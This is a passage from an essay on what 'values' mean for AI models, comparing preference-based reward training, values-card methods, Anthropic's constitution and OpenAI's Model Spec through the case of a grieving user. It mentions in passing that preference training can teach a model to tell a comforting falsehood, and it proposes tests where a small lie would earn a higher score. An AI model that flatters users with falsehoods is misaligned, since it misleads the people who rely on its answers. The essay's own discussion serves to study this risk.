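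Some values appeared in almost every context, while others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of disputed events. Claude also tended to repeat values that users had expressed, such as authenticity. When a value appears mainly because the user mentioned it first, it looks more like politeness than something the model pursues across situations. The roughly 3 per cent of conversations in which Claude resisted a user's values are better evidence of its own values, because agreeing would have been easier.

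This method avoids the artificial choices of a questionnaire, but it is open to the same charge of circularity that Blake and Davis made against sociologists. To answer that charge, researchers would have to predict replies in new conversations, preferably ones in which the value conflicts with what the user wants to hear.

Researchers could test for a motive in a similar way. If a model ranks honesty first in several survey formats, they could give it a task, such as writing up a failed experiment, in which a small lie would earn a higher score and the instructions don't mention honesty. If models that ranked honesty higher lied less across many such tasks, the survey would have measured something that guides conduct.

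### What developers mean by value

Developers have often treated a person's values as preferences. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, which he took to cover everything a person might care about. The usual training method works with something much narrower. People compare two replies to the same message, and a program learns a score r for each reply such that

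P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70 per cent of the raters prefer reply A, its score should be 0.85 higher than B's, because ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The score does not record why they preferred it. Some may have found A truer, others kinder or shorter. A model trained only to get the highest score would give reply A to everyone, including people like those who preferred B.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue against this approach. They say that preferences leave out the meaning of people's values, and that a utility function cannot represent someone who finds two goods impossible to compare. They also think that adding up the preferences of people who disagree is a poor way to decide what a system should do for all of them. They argue that a system should instead follow norms that suit its role, such as the role of an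 assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. Kim and colleagues also argue that training on preferences captures surface-level choices instead of the principles behind them.

A defender of preferences could reply that these objections apply mostly to crude preferences, recorded in a few seconds by a stranger, and that a better guide is what a person would want after learning the facts and thinking them over. But nobody can observe such preferences, so the developer loses the main advantage of the approach, that raters could just click on one of two replies. Norms also have a drawback, because somebody must decide who takes part in the agreement and what happens when the participants can't agree.

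*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, defines values as criteria that people pay attention to when they choose. The criteria must matter to the person as part of living well, and not only as a means to something else. A father choosing a school, for example, might pay attention to whether the children there ask questions without fear. Such a criterion is much more specific than "self-direction". The definition is close to the philosophers' idea of valuing as a policy about what to count as a reason.

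A chatbot collected such criteria by interviewing 500 Americans about how a model should answer difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It summarised each person's criteria on a card. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one card's criteria to another's would have become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network. Most participants felt that the process represented them and thought the result was fair.

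The cards record reasons that a click leaves out, and they can show where people on opposite sides agree. Two people who disagree about abortion, for example, may both want the girl to talk to someone she trusts. But people may have formed some of the criteria during the interview, with help from a fluent interviewer. The method also leaves the hardest question, what "wiser" means, to each participant. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the idea to institutions such as markets and call for "thick" models of value, which would separate lasting values from passing wants and social pressure.

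The companies' own documents rely less on theory. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 explains good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation combined with the practical wisdom to apply this skillfully". It says that ethical words have their ordinary meanings, and it generally relies on judgement more than rules, apart from a short list of things Claude must never do. A value in this sense is a character trait that the person or model also endorses.

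OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions from late 2025, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then those from users. Its section "No other objectives" tells the model not to pursue goals of its own beyond what these instructions imply. The model should still be honest and kind, because the Spec requires it.

The two documents would often call for the same reply, and differ mainly in what would count as success. An evaluator can read a thousand replies and judge whether they follow the Model Spec. It is much harder to check whether Claude has "genuine care", for the same reasons that survey answers are weak evidence of a motive. Anthropic is betting that a model that cares will behave well in cases no rule covers, while OpenAI's approach is safer if the model's judgement turns out to be worse than its instructions.

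### One question from a grieving user

Suppose Nadia's father died of a heart attack three weeks ago. He had chest pains the evening before, and she told him to see his doctor in the morning. She asks a chatbot whether he would still be alive if she had called an ambulance, and the honest answer is that he might be.

| What a value is | The instruction it gives for Nadia's question |
|---|---|
| A preference between replies | Give the reply that people in her position would choose |
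| A preference on reflection | Give the reply she would want if she knew the facts and had time to think |
| A norm for a role | Do what bereaved people, doctors and counsellors could agree an assistant should do |
| A criterion people attend to | Notice whether she wants facts or company, and what would let her remember him without replaying that evening |
| A level on Schwartz's list | Express benevolence strongly |
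| A trait of character (Anthropic) | Care about her, tell her nothing false, and use judgement about what to emphasise |
| A ranked instruction (OpenAI) | Answer what she means to ask, honestly and with support, within the rules |

The first instruction could easily produce a lie. If most raters prefer "There was nothing you could have done", a model trained on their choices will learn to say it, even to a daughter who later hears otherwise from a cardiologist. The second might rule out the lie, but only if Nadia would want the truth on reflection, which the model would have to guess.

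Kim and colleagues steer models by naming a value and a strength, with instructions like "Express benevolence strongly." But Schwartz's list puts both "helpful" and "honest" under benevolence, so raising it does not determine whether the model should comfort Nadia or answer her. The ten values were meant for comparing people, and they are too broad to show how a model should respond in a single conversation.

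The criteria are the most useful for writing the reply because they describe what to look for in her message, but they don't cover what to do if she wants facts that will hurt her. Anthropic's constitution discusses a very similar case, in which someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness. It advises Claude to point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the grief reflects how much the person cared, without claiming that nothing could have been done. The Model Spec says the model should let people who are struggling feel heard, without assuming that it knows what they are going through.

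A good reply to Nadia might satisfy five or six of these instructions at once, so her question alone would not show which of them a model had learned, but a second question could. Suppose she writes a month later that her mother now has chest pains and that she doesn't want to make a fuss. A model that had only learned to reassure grieving people might reassure her again, but one that had learned to care about her, or to attend to what was at stake, would tell her to call an ambulance.
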